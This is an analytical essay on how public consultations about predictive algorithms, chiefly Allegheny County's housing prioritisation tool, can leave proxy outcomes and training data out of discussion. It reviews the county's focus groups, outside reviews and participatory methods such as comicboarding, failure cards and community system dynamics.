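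The guide also contains some encouragement. One prompt says that, according to research, the current assessment "is not very effective". A later passage says that feedback from various experts has been "very supportive so far" and invites participants to give theirs. The department does not record whether facilitators read this passage aloud, but it comes after the heading for closing the session, so most of the discussion would have been over by then.

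### Why residents preferred the change

The county had good reasons to replace the old questionnaire, the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. It could take 45 minutes, and it asked people in a housing crisis whether they had tried to harm themselves or exchanged sex for money. Participants described having to repeat painful stories to strangers. Some had watched older residents become frustrated on the phone, and one of those residents hung up. Overall, the participants preferred the new process, as long as the data were accurate and the county guarded against bias.

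The questionnaire also predicted the three outcomes poorly. The Centre for Social Data Analytics found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.59 for it, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for the new tool. Some of this difference is expected, because the researchers had trained the new tool on those outcomes. But they also found that many people with a jail record had told interviewers they had never been in jail, which is a serious problem for any method that relies on self-reporting.

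The researchers then simulated who would get the 415 places expected to come free for single people. Replacing the questionnaire would give 239 of those places to different people. Black people would receive 76 more places. Chronically homeless people would receive 242 instead of 298, even with the county's priority rules in force. The focus group report mentions that Black households without children would tend to score higher. It omits the loss of places for chronically homeless people, although the department had recruited two of the five focus groups partly from this population.

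Participants were comparing two ways of being assessed. Their preference is good evidence for dropping the questionnaire, but it can't show whether they thought emergency room visits were a sensible measure of harm, because the county could have replaced the questionnaire and predicted a different outcome.

### The hospital remark and the county's replies

One participant nevertheless found a weakness in the proxy. The department paraphrased the participant as saying that assumptions behind "certain variables" might not match people's lives. The example was hospital visits. A person might go to hospital for treatment or for shelter, and the records might not show which. The guide's list of data sources doesn't mention hospitals. The participant may have thought of them because the old questionnaire asked about emergency room visits, or because of something a facilitator said or showed. Workers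 in the county made a similar point when Kuo and colleagues later studied the same tool.

The remark could apply to past visits, which the tool used as a feature, or to future visits, which it predicted. As in the invented county, visits made for warmth could raise the scores of people who are not ill. The researchers had chosen emergency room visits as a proxy for unmanaged physical illness, and visits made for warmth are misleading for that purpose. Raising these people's scores may not be a mistake, though, because someone with nowhere warmer to sleep than a waiting room probably needs a home. Whether such visits should count depends on what the county means by harm, which was not among the guide's questions.

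The department discussed the remark under the heading of bias and stereotypes. It replied that it checked the accuracy of its data and had a website where people could view their records and report errors. It added that the developers and Eticas had tested the model for bias by race, gender, disability, age and veteran status, and that workers would continue to use their own judgement.

Neither the data checks nor the bias tests could catch the problem, because a visit made for shelter is still a correctly recorded visit. The department's most relevant reply is that staff can use their judgement. In the FAQ, it adds that workers can discuss a case with colleagues if the score does not fit what the applicant has told them. But this works only if the reason for a hospital visit comes up, and the new process removed many of the questions that might have prompted someone to mention it. Some participants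 had wanted the assessment itself to consider details such as a person's emerging needs.

The objection became less specific in the FAQ. In the 2020 edition, the department acknowledges a concern that county data "may not tell the complete story" about a person's risk. Below this, a table of the department's responses to concerns has only two rows, one for missing information and one for inaccurate information. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) repeats the sentence and the two rows. The main addition to the table is a system that alerts staff to unusual changes in the data or the scores. Visits for shelter are not unusual in these records, so the system is unlikely to flag them.

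The county's best answer to the remark is a comparison of death rates elsewhere in the 2026 FAQ. People whom the model placed in the top tenth for risk were 2.09 times as likely to die within a year as everyone else, and the department takes this to suggest that the outcomes are "a good proxy for harm if left unhoused". The comparison is valuable because it doesn't depend on whether people went to hospital. The researchers had wanted such a check because they recognised that people who use services may be in less danger than people who cannot reach them, such as someone without transport to an emergency room.

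But with a ratio of 2.09, most of the deaths are still outside the top group. Suppose that out of 1,000 applicants, 1% of the 900 with lower scores die within a year. That makes nine deaths, compared with about two among the 100 with the highest scores, so the top tenth accounts for only 19% of the deaths. With the higher ratio of 3.6 from the 2020 paper, it would account for 29%. These figures don't measure how many of the others who died had stayed away from hospitals, but the county could look into this by reviewing their cases.

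### What the outside reviewers made of the outcomes

Castillo and colleagues did ask whether the three events chosen as outcomes measured the risk of homelessness over the next year, and whether some people at high risk might rarely use mental health services, visit emergency rooms or go to jail. They rated this danger as low because they had found only small differences in error rates by race, gender and veteran status.

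The reviewers measured the false negative rate, among other things. This is the share of people who had the recorded event but had not received a high score. Among single people who made the emergency room visits, the model missed 57% of women and 41% of men. The reviewers rated the risk to women separately, as medium. A woman who was seriously ill but never went to hospital would not be counted, because the calculation includes only people who made the visits. The county can therefore learn very little from the low rating about people who avoid services.

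The reviewers had also asked about homelessness, which the tool did not predict at the time. An update in 2025 added it as an outcome. *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' report on that update, puts the older version's AUC for homelessness at only 0.54.

Elsewhere in the review, Castillo and colleagues raise a concern close to the participant's objection, warning that an algorithm that relies on contact with public services will wrongly assess people who are afraid of doctors or don't know about those services. They cite the study of health costs described in the previous section and say that designers should consider such problems when choosing proxies. In their closing recommendations, however, they focus on monitoring differences between groups, rebuilding the model every year, training staff and explaining the tool to the people it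 scores, and do not suggest that the county reconsider its choice of outcomes.

*DHS's Response to Eticas' Report* (2020) addressed five findings from the review, on accuracy, discrimination, future rebuilding of the tool, explanation, and acceptance by workers and clients. The department agreed with most of them and promised regular monitoring. None of the findings concerned the choice of outcomes, so the department was not prompted to defend it.

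### What the county credits to community input

On its web page *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services*, the department describes "rich public engagement" and says that community feedback led to quality checks on the data and a self-report alternative. The claim about quality checks is hard to reconcile with the focus group report, according to which the department was monitoring the data long before it planned the tool, though feedback may have led it to add further checks.

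The self-report alternative addresses a concern that residents did raise. One participant, who had recently moved from another state, pointed out that the county might have no records for someone like her. Staff now use a questionnaire to score people with too little history in the county's data, about 5% of cases by the department's estimate. Other meetings may also have prompted the idea, since the reviewers were already describing an alternative score in March 2020.

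Front-line staff clearly influenced this questionnaire. The researchers left out 39 of the old questions because the staff who would have to ask them found them uncomfortable or repetitive. The department also reworded the remaining questions to make them less distressing.

The alternative doesn't resolve the objection about hospitals, because the researchers trained it on the same three outcomes. An applicant with no records still gets a score based on the predicted risk of jail, a psychiatric stay and frequent emergency room visits. The form asks whether people avoid getting help when they are ill, which could identify those whom hospital records miss. But in the 2020 list of answers that the models used, the only entries for this question are a refusal to answer and a missing answer, so saying yes or no appears to have made no difference to the score.

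## How a consultation keeps modelling choices out of view

Facilitators in Allegheny County described the prediction as a risk of harmful experiences, asked mainly about the assessment process, and met shelter residents after the developers had settled on three outcomes. Other organisations have done the same, and some have also asked people to choose among options the developers fixed, consulted professionals instead of the people scored, or explained individual scores without discussing what the model predicts. Each of these six faults can keep proxy outcomes and training data out of a discussion, even when the organisers mean well. An assessor should consider the defence for each before criticising an agency.

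### Naming the construct instead of the event

An organiser who says that a model predicts "risk of harm" names the construct but leaves out the target variable. Almost everyone agrees that people at risk of harm should come first, so participants have little to object to. If the invented county said instead that its model predicts who will make four emergency room visits in a year, a participant might think of someone in danger who never goes to hospital.

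Researchers can make the same omission. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, asked 12 people about a tool for screening calls to a child abuse hotline. The diagrams used to explain error rates showed children who were "truly at high risk" and children who were not. Nobody can observe true risk directly, so developers of a real system have to count errors against a recorded event, such as a later removal from home. The diagrams gave participants no reason to ask which event.

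The fault is easy to find in the invitation, slides and handouts, which should state the predicted event, the period it covers and any threshold, such as four visits. If participants could not have worked out from these materials which record would later show whether a prediction was right, they saw only the construct.

The usual defence of leaving out modelling choices is that plain language helps people take part. This is a good reason before the developers have chosen a target, because asking people what harm means to them, without mentioning hospitals, may produce better ideas for what to predict. Once the developers have chosen a target such as "four or more trips to the emergency room", they can state it in plain language, so the need for plain language is no longer a reason to leave it out.

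### Asking about the service

Many organisers ask about the parts of a system that people can see. Delgado and colleagues found this pattern in their review, where they counted questions about how to explain a model's outputs as input on the interface.

Questions about data can also leave out whether the data suits the prediction. Pandey and Saxena looked at records of public meetings about the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores calls about possible child abuse and is separate from the county's housing assessment. One topic was whether the tool would collect or share new data about families. Presenters answered that it used only data the county already collected and owned. That answer addresses a privacy concern, but families could accept it and still doubt that those records show which children are in danger.

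For each question in the guide, an assessor can ask what the agency would have changed if everyone had given the same unwelcome answer. If every resident had said the phone call was too long, for example, the agency could have shortened it. If no answer to any question could have changed a score, the consultation was about the service rather than the model.

Consultations about the service can still be worth holding, because a lot depends on how staff use a score. According to an analysis of the screening tool cited by Pandey and Saxena, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of calls sent for investigation, but workers' judgement reduced it to 9%. An agency that asked only about the target would have missed the effect of workers' judgement.

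### Choosing among options the developers fixed

Some methods let people change an algorithm directly. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The researchers wanted an algorithm that balanced need against driving distance, and asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to set the balance.

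Each participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and decided which of the two should get a donation. Eight factors described each recipient, including travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. From these choices the researchers fitted a personal model, which gives recipient x a value for participant i:

μᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x

Here x lists the recipient's factors and βᵢ the weights that best fit the participant's choices. The model allows for inconsistency by assuming that each of a person's judgements varies randomly around this value. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who then compared the two versions, ten thought the fitted model represented them better.

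When a donation comes in, each personal model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings using the Borda rule. If there are m recipients, the one in position k on a participant's list gets m − k points, and the recipient with the most points comes first. According to *WeBuildAI*, participants said that, on average, the non-profit's staff should have 46% of the voting power, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. A staff member sees the top twelve recipients and makes the final choice.

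When tested on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without losing efficiency. Participants considered it fair, and building the models exposed inconsistencies in how staff made decisions. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote for AI systems assembled from models that different people contribute, but its test systems were run centrally and did not try collective governance.

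Cheng and colleagues asked for judgements about fairness instead. For each of five attributes, including the child's age and the family's race, participants considered three definitions of fairness: the algorithm ignores the attribute, flags the same proportion of each group as high risk, or makes errors at the same rates in each group. Participants supported equal error rates in two-thirds of their answers and the other two definitions in just over 40%. They also compared 14 pairs of cases. For each pair, they could give both cases the same priority, put one first, decline to answer or say they had no opinion. They all agreed on only one pair.

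Developers can feed such answers into a model, for example by requiring it to score case A above case B. Participants in the interviews split evenly on whether a fair algorithm should flag equal proportions of each race. An agency might not have expected this, since people often cite the high proportion of Black children in foster care as a sign of bias.

Robertson and Salehi object that methods like these give people no way to reject the problem as the developers have posed it. They argue that combining people's preferences assumes that people have settled preferences among the available options, that these preferences contain everything relevant, and that combining them shows what is best for the group. San Francisco's school assignment system satisfied none of these assumptions well. Parents formed their preferences partly by asking other parents, and even if every child had got their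 first choice, the schools would still have been segregated.

To see how the objection applies to a score, suppose the invented county uses the food donation method to rank applicants for housing, but offers participants only two factors, emergency room visits and jail bookings. Hugo has two visits, Ines has two bookings, and Gina, who avoids hospitals, has neither. One participant gives three points for each visit and one for each booking, a second gives one and three, and a third gives two and one. Hugo comes first on two lists and Ines comes first on the other. With two Borda points for first place, one for second and none for third, Hugo gets 5, Ines gets 4 and Gina gets 0. Gina would stay last under any positive weights, because each weight multiplies zero, so her rank could change only if somebody added a factor.

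The food donation project partly avoided this problem because its factors came from earlier interviews with stakeholders. But the researchers kept only the factors that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. Some stakeholders thought it mattered how quickly an organisation could hand out food, but this is not one of the eight factors. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) warns that voting on badly described options cannot reveal what people really think.

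Fixed answers can also hide a criticism that someone does make. A social worker in the study by Cheng and colleagues opposed flagging equal proportions of each age group, partly because more adults see school-age children, so more of these children may be reported without more of them being abused. This is a criticism of the records, but in the tally it is a "no" to one definition of fairness. The criticism itself was preserved because the researchers recorded and transcribed the interviews.

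An assessor should therefore ask for the answer sheet and any earlier list of factors or options, and find out who shortened that list and why. The sheet should have room for "something else" and "this is the wrong question", and the agency should be able to say what it did with those answers.

Fixed options are useful because developers don't have to interpret them. Lee and colleagues point out that when studies collect general opinions, designers have to turn those opinions into an algorithm and can introduce errors. Robertson and Salehi suggest that families could express preferences about an algorithm's settings, as in the food donation project, as well as about schools. They also want the public to discuss which options should be available. The county would need that discussion before anyone could vote for a factor that helped Gina.

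### Asking after the model is built

Changing the target variable may require different records, another round of model training and testing, and sometimes a new contract. By the time a model is ready to launch, rewriting a leaflet or retraining staff is far cheaper, so an agency can most easily accept comments that ask for those changes.

Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 projects and found that participation mostly took place after developers had decided a system's scope and purpose. Only three projects involved community stakeholders throughout, and 57 of the 68 that collected preferences or values did so only once. Eight projects, or 10%, involved people in setting scope and purpose, though Gautam (2024) gives the figure as ten when citing the review in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*.

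The newer atlas by Mushkani suggests that earlier involvement is possible. Of its 131 projects, 85 had participation in problem formulation, 57 in evaluation, 33 in deployment and 24 in design, and a project can appear under several stages. However, Mushkani describes the early participation as agenda setting, so these figures do not show how many people discussed a particular target variable. Only six of the projects are public consultations, the format many agencies use.

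Agencies can settle the main choices in a contract before anyone holds a meeting. Pandey and Saxena describe how Detroit's police bought a facial recognition system in 2017 without public input or a council vote. When the contract came up for renewal in 2020, residents spoke against it at a council meeting, but the council renewed it. Oakland's council must consider a privacy commission's recommendation before it approves any surveillance technology. But the commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that officials had not given it documents it requested. Agencies also buy the kind of predictive system discussed here through contracts, though neither city's case involved one.

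To check the timing of a consultation, an assessor needs the dates of the contract, the choice of target, the first session and the launch. The contract should also show who would pay to retrain the model on a different target. If nobody had set aside money or time for retraining, an objection to the target had little chance of changing it.

Two published standards can help with the rest of the file. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a scoring guide for rating whether stakeholders can comment on problem formulation and, separately, whether their input affected the final decisions in statistical modelling. Mushkani's minimum record of participation covers at what stage people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they influenced and how their input reached those decisions, so an agency that can supply only an attendance figure has not met it.

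Agencies can have reasonable grounds for waiting to consult people. Gautam, a critic of weak participation, accepts that people find it hard to judge a system's effects while developers are still designing it. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultations with no visible result tire people out. An agency with the budget for one meeting might therefore prefer to show people a working model. That is defensible if the model is a draft and the agency can still change the target.

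### Letting professionals speak for the people scored

Allegheny County has described community engagement as a priority in developing its child welfare tool, and counts six meetings about the project, including three early ones with "key external stakeholders". Pandey and Saxena used a separate evaluation to identify these stakeholders as department staff, caseworkers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families do not appear as participants in any of the 22 documents Pandey and Saxena read, although researchers had consulted affected families in a separate study.

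Delgado and colleagues found several kinds of stand-in, including teachers who played children and actors who played patients. One interviewee relied on policymakers to "somehow summarize whatever the affected users are saying". The practice continues in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which studied a municipal algorithm with city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups, chosen for their expertise in governing such systems and their understanding of how the systems affect citizens.

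Professionals can miss problems with a proxy because they mostly know the people who reach them. A hospital social worker could describe the county's frequent visitors in detail but would rarely meet Gina. Staff may also be reluctant to criticise the records their own organisation supplies.

Some reasons for using stand-ins are hard to dismiss. Lee and colleagues did not include the people who eat the donated food, because they generally don't know how it reaches them and the non-profit had no contact details for them. Staff who served them spoke on their behalf. Cheng and colleagues did not interview parents involved with the county's child welfare system, for ethical reasons. Professionals also know things that the people scored cannot, such as how caseworkers chose between similar applicants in 2020. But even with good reasons for using stand-ins, a consultation still lacks what the missing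 people might have said, and its report should include that limitation.

An assessor can replace words such as "community" and "external stakeholders" with the participants' job titles, then count how many participants the system has scored or could score. Who chose the participants also matters. Project leads chose them in 74 of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed.

### Explaining one score at a time

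Agencies often explain a score by listing the features that raised or lowered it most. Suppose Gina asks why her score is so low, and the county replies that she had no emergency room visits and no jail bookings last year. Both facts are correct, so she has no error to report. She has learned that past visits count, but not that the model predicts future visits or that the county treats those future visits as a sign of harm.

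More elaborate explanations can have the same limit. The first study in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) gave 58 people without AI training a set of 1,000 loan applications, each with the model's decision. Participants could see how features influenced decisions across the whole model, mark a decision as fair or unfair, and change how much each feature should count.

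Participants could not change the target, which was whether past clients had difficulty making payments. When the researchers retrained the model using the feedback, they tested it on records with that same target. They had also removed 71 features before anyone took part, because too many values were missing or the definitions were unclear. A participant who thought that late wages explained many payment difficulties could have marked individual refusals as unfair, but had no way to question what the lender was predicting.

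The documents to ask for are a sample explanation and the appeal form. The explanation should name the event the system predicts as well as the features it uses. If the appeal form accepts only corrections to records, people can't use it to object to the choice of event.

People need reasons for their own scores, if only to catch mistakes. A general account of proxy outcomes would not tell Gina whether the county had mixed up her records. Individual explanations can also reveal a bad proxy if someone compares them. If ten seriously ill applicants all score low because they have no hospital visits, that is evidence against the proxy, but each applicant sees only their own letter.

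### Whether people can discuss these choices

Some developers attribute general feedback to participants' lack of expertise rather than to the six faults. One person Delgado and colleagues interviewed believed that community members without AI expertise "just cannot discuss it", and another thought these members had no idea how the technology worked. If the developers are right, correcting the six faults would achieve little.

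There is some evidence for this view. Participants in the child welfare study found it hard to compare cases that differed in several ways at once, even after the researchers had left out most of the tool's 100 or more attributes to make the task manageable. People also understood the fairness questions differently. Some thought they were about what would be enough for fairness, some about what fairness requires, and others about what a rule should force developers to do.

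But these participants were struggling with many attributes at once and with abstract definitions. Whether sick people always go to hospital is a much easier question. The interviewee who said that people cannot discuss the technology added that developers need to explain the effects of different design choices so that the conversation can start. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes this as mutual learning, a principle that Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed in the 1970s. Designers learn how people work, and those people learn what the technology could do. The paper cites a project in which contributors without formal training helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages. Those contributors were using their knowledge of a language, so the project offers little evidence about whether people can criticise a proxy. Mothilal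 and colleagues found that developers also have trouble naming their own assumptions.

People may be able to discuss modelling choices but not want to. In the food donation project, 15 of the 23 participants completed all the individual sessions, and the others stopped because their schedules or jobs changed. Thirteen chose to answer another 50 to 100 comparison questions. But the participants were volunteers who received $10 an hour, and of the 16 who gave details about themselves, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. Someone looking for a place to sleep may be less willing to attend a fifth session. Parents in San Francisco found it frustrating to research 72 elementary schools, even though they had a direct interest in the result.

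Stakeholders' lack of time is a real obstacle and a reason to keep sessions short and pay people properly. The evidence that they lack the ability is weaker, because it comes mostly from developers' impressions and from tasks harder than judging a proxy. A fairer test is to tell people what a model predicts and see what they say, as researchers did in studies described in the next section.

### Values for the public, technique for experts

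Another defence of leaving modelling choices out of a consultation is that people could discuss them but shouldn't have to. On this view, the public should decide what matters and experts should work out how to measure it. Residents can tell a council that a bridge must be safe without choosing the steel. General feedback would then give an agency what it needs, without participants having to learn about target variables.

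This division of labour works only if the experts' choices follow from the public's values, and often they don't. Lee and colleagues point out that even people who fully agree on moral principles tend to disagree about the objectives, measures and thresholds that put them into practice. For example, equal error rates, the most popular principle in the child welfare study, does not specify whether the model should predict later calls to the hotline, removals from home or something else. Gautam adds that people who discuss only high-level values may agree to a system without knowing that it depends on surveillance or on collecting large amounts of data.

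The choice of a proxy also depends on facts that neither group in this division is responsible for supplying. Whether ill people stay away from emergency rooms, for example, is a factual question that statistical training doesn't answer, but outreach workers and people who sleep outdoors may know. *Co-Producing AI* cites studies suggesting that frontline users can spot risks that developers miss, but those users can hardly point them out if organisers ask only about their values.

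The argument is stronger when a sensitivity analysis shows that a choice makes little difference to who gets a home. Developers can reasonably settle those choices themselves, but a choice that changes who gets many of the homes needs public discussion, however technical it looks.

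## Showing participants the system one part at a time

After Allegheny County began using its housing tool, Kuo and colleagues tried telling people what the model predicts. They gave the tool a pseudonym, but their references include the Allegheny Housing Assessment's documents, and the three predicted outcomes match that tool's. They used a method called AI lifecycle comicboarding, in which a facilitator takes one person through a series of short comic strips, each about one stage of building or using the system. Each strip has a blank panel where participants say what they would do, usually followed by a panel showing what the developers did.

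Earlier researchers had used comicboarding to get design ideas from children. People with little experience of brainstorming can often continue a story that someone else has started, and pictures with short captions help those who don't read well. Low literacy makes it hard for many unhoused people to take part in design sessions.

### How a board works

Participants first learn from the board on predicted outcomes that the computer predicts "challenging situations" from an applicant's personal information and turns the predictions into a score. Applicants with higher scores are more likely to get housing. At the blank panel, the facilitator asks which situations the computer should predict. The facilitator waits for the participant's answer before uncovering the last panel, which lists the county's three outcomes. A participant who suggested assault or freezing to death can then see that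 neither is on the list.

There are eight boards:

| Board, in the order shown | Question at the blank panel | What the last panel reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Task definition | How should the county prioritise thousands of applicants? | A computer advises staff, using each person's risk of harm if they stay unhoused |
| Data curation | What personal information should the computer consider? | Information from ten domains, without race |
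| Model definition | Which challenging situations should count? | A psychiatric stay, a jail booking, four or more emergency room visits |
| Training | How might the computer get things wrong? | It predicts fairly accurately for 4,000 past profiles |
| Testing | What would success mean? | A scientist measures accuracy and fairness and finds the tool better than the old one |
| Deployment | How should staff use the scores? | People believed to be at higher risk go ahead on the waiting list |
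| Feedback | How else could the county gather feedback? | A dedicated phone number and interviews by independent researchers |
| Problem formulation | How else could a computer support people experiencing homelessness? | Nothing, because the researchers left this panel open |

An organiser who borrows these questions should change the one about data. It covers the features, and none of the eight questions is about whose records are missing. The opening panels mention the 4,000 past profiles, and participants later criticised the training data, but a direct question would be more reliable. The problem formulation question is also worded as if a computer will be used. Some participants still objected to ranking people, but less confident participants might not have.

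The testing board describes the tool as better than the old one but doesn't explain that the developers judged this mainly by the three outcomes they had chosen. One county worker noticed the omission and asked, "Whose version of better is that?"

### Turning technical reports into panels

The researchers took their facts from long technical reports published by the county, including the developers' account of the model and the Eticas review. They then checked the boards with the county over several meetings. Organisers should do the same, because small errors are easy to make. The threshold is four or more emergency room visits on the board but more than four in the paper's description, and the county's documents contain the same inconsistency.

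The main character, Jamie, has no stated gender. Participants could talk about what might happen to Jamie and choose whether to mention their own experience of homelessness.

An organiser who has already listed the system's choices and assumptions has most of the material for a set of boards. Each choice goes on a last panel, and participants use the blank panel to make that choice themselves. The assumption behind the choice is best kept for a follow-up question, because participants who first hear, for example, that equally sick people make about the same number of hospital visits are already responding to the developers' reasoning.

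### Running the session

Kuo and colleagues met participants one at a time because they expected people to be less open in front of others. A shelter resident might hesitate to criticise the score in front of a worker who helps run it. Each session began with a few questions about the participant's background.

After the participant had answered the blank panel, the facilitator shared a few comments from earlier participants, with names removed, so that the groups could still respond to one another. The participant could agree, disagree or add something. Then the facilitator uncovered the last panel and asked how the real design compared with the participant's own. One drawback is that people interviewed later had heard some of the earlier criticisms, so several people making the same point can't be counted as independent evidence.

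Problem formulation is normally the first stage of a project, but the researchers put it last because the tool was already in use and they thought people could suggest a wider range of alternatives once they understood how it worked. For a system still being planned, they encourage trying other orders, such as starting with problem formulation, and the last panels can show a proposed design. When problem formulation comes last, participants spend most of the session on the details of a score they may not want. The facilitator can reduce this problem by saying at the start that participants are welcome to object to the whole system at any point.

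The study had 21 participants: four county workers, five staff members of non-profit service providers, and 12 people who were or had been homeless. Sessions lasted 108 minutes on average, or about 38 hours in all, and each person received $60. The payments came to $1,260, so most of the cost was staff time. The researchers recruited unhoused people through county workers and service providers those people already trusted, so they probably missed people who avoid services altogether.

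### What participants said about the outcomes

A service provider pointed out that psychiatric stays and the other predicted events cost public institutions a lot of money. The model might therefore be measuring cost to those institutions more than harm to people. A formerly homeless participant similarly said that the tool seemed to favour people who cause problems for others over people "suffering internally". If they are right, the county's tool has a problem like that of the hospital model that predicted medical costs.

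Participants also raised the points about hospital records from the first section: some people visit to escape the cold, free clinics and medical outreach teams don't track patients' records, and some people stop going to hospital. One county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week for two years, then stops and turns out to be living in a tent. The worker thought this person's health had probably got worse, but the tool could well rate them as lower risk because their visits dropped.

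Two people who had experienced homelessness explained why someone might avoid hospitals. One went in with severe pain and left after staff searched him three times. He believed they suspected him of carrying drugs because of his record. The other said doctors misdiagnosed her cancer because they thought she had come for free opioids.

### What they said about the records

Participants named several groups whose records might be incomplete or wrong. Young adults and newly homeless people may have little history with the county. A service provider thought a 25-year-old woman alone on the street for the first time was in more danger than someone who had been homeless for years, yet would score zero or one. People fleeing domestic violence may give false details so that their abuser can't find them. A medical provider worried most about people who have never been admitted to a psychiatric hospital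 and who sleep beside busy junctions because the traffic drowns out the voices in their heads.

One county worker had seen a change in who applied, and so knew of a gap in the records. The past profiles described people who phoned the county for help, but outreach staff had since become better at finding people who didn't phone.

Participants also commented on how staff used the score. A worker described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only three. Another said some people with the top score of ten had gone into housing programmes with little support because those had more places, and some found this traumatic. These accounts are evidence against the assumption that giving homes to the highest scorers prevents the most harm, and better prediction wouldn't fix that problem.

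### Where they disagreed

When participants learned that the model did not use race, some thought this was a mistake. One service provider argued that Black people face discrimination every day and that a tool can't be equitable if it ignores this. Several unhoused participants wanted the process to be blind to such characteristics. One of them, who was African American, said that race wasn't "a big deal because everybody has their battles".

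Kuo and colleagues don't count how many people held each view or try to settle the dispute. An organiser should report both positions and which groups expressed them. An organiser who had relied on service providers to speak for unhoused people might have heard only one side.

Participants also disagreed about whether to rank people at all. Some said that everyone has a right to housing and that the county should build more homes or prevent homelessness earlier. Others accepted that scarce homes must go to somebody first but objected to how the tool chose. The detailed boards therefore didn't stop people from rejecting the idea of ranking altogether.

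### How strong the evidence is

In the study, people without AI training explained how particular records could mislead a particular model. This is good evidence that community members can give useful feedback on the tool itself, and not only on their experience of the housing programme, which one county worker had doubted. However, most of the published quotations about proxies come from county workers and service providers, so there is less evidence that the people being scored can give this kind of feedback.

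The study is much weaker evidence that the comic strips made the difference, because it had no comparison group. The county's 2020 focus groups, which produced a single remark about hospital visits, offer a rough contrast, but they also differed in timing, format, facilitators and participants, any of which could explain the result. One service provider in the later study said they had known the tool only "in general terms" before seeing the boards. This supports the method, although the provider was speaking to the people who had designed it.

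The researchers also analysed comments from all the boards together, partly because participants kept going back to earlier ones. So the paper can't show which board led to which criticism. Kuo and colleagues call for controlled comparisons with ordinary interviews.

An organiser could run a small comparison without hiding anything from participants. Everyone hears the same general description of the system, then a randomly chosen half answer the question "What worries you about this?" before seeing the boards, and the other half answer it afterwards. Someone who doesn't know which half answered first counts how many people in each half mention the predicted event or the records. With ten people in each half, a result of one against seven would be hard to explain by chance, but three against five could easily be chance.

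Another limit is that the researchers chose which decisions to show. Participants saw no board on whether a jail booking should earn as many points as a psychiatric stay, and none showing that the developers had considered using contact with substance use services and dropped it. Participants can't easily object to a choice that isn't on a board. Someone outside the development team, such as a shelter manager, can help by looking through the full list of choices and picking some for the boards.

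The study did not test whether the feedback changed the model. Some service providers contacted the county afterwards to suggest improvements, but the paper leaves it to future work to determine how agencies should use such feedback.

### Failure cards

*AI Failure Cards* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024), a later study of the same housing tool, also used comic strips. It began with people the tool appeared to have failed. Two service providers who co-wrote the paper collected 45 accounts of harm through their personal networks. The team grouped the accounts by cause into seven recurring failures, which matched those in Wang and colleagues' critique of predictive optimisation. The failures include misleading proxies, training data that don't match the people scored, and the lack of any way to challenge a score.

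A fictional four-panel story illustrates each failure. In one, Charlie avoids mental health services after traumatic experiences in institutions, and gets a lower score as a result. Participants say whether they recognise the situation and what could help. Nine more cards suggest responses for people who find it hard to think of their own.

The 22 participants were 11 people with experience of homelessness, eight frontline workers and service providers, and three policy advocates. Most took part in workshops with others from the same group. The eight sessions averaged 96 minutes, so the team spent less than 13 hours with participants, about a third of the time comicboarding took for almost the same number of people.

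The stories prompted participants to add new details. One man said that many people avoid the emergency room because it is expensive, a reason unrelated to trust. Another, who had moved from a different county, recognised his own case in the card about training data because the local records contained nothing about him. A frontline participant warned that people with severe addictions may be more likely to die of an overdose in a home of their own, where nobody is watching out for them.

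Another participant suggested counting visits to street medical teams, which "have documentation of their clients". This conflicts with what people told Kuo and colleagues about outreach teams. Each claim may be true of different teams, and the county could ask the teams to find out. Organisers should expect to check some of what participants say, as they would the developers' claims.

Failure cards are leading. A participant who reads that a proxy harmed Charlie has been told that the proxy is bad, so their agreement is weak evidence. New facts that participants contribute, such as the cost of emergency care, are more useful. The cards also show only failures that somebody has noticed, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that others may remain unknown. Their study, like the comicboarding study, had no comparison group.

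The method's materials are now open to anyone, and social work students in Pittsburgh are learning to use them, according to the Block Center's *CommunityAI*, a Carnegie Mellon University web page. The wider project has also led to a chatbot for mental health support workers in New Jersey. The page reports no test of whether the cards produce more specific criticism than an ordinary interview.

### Drawing causes before choosing a target

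Comicboards and failure cards can only be used once there is a design to show people. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) proposes working with affected people before anyone has chosen a target. In community-based system dynamics, participants draw the causes and effects behind a problem. They mark an arrow with a plus sign if a rise in the cause raises the effect, and with a minus sign if it lowers the effect.

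In the invented county, participants might draw plus arrows from illness and cold nights to emergency room visits, and a minus arrow from bad treatment in hospital to visits. Plus arrows would also run from visits to the score and from the score to a home, and a minus arrow would run from the home back to illness. This makes a loop in which illness leads to visits, visits lead to a home, and the home reduces illness. Participants can see on paper, before anyone trains a model, that the loop leaves out Gina, who avoids hospitals.

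The next step is a diagram of quantities that build up or drain away, such as the number of people with loans. A computer can then simulate the diagram. Small clouds mark the edges of what the model covers. In the paper's lending example, people who default disappear into a cloud, so the model treats them as having no further effect on the system, a boundary that participants could also question.

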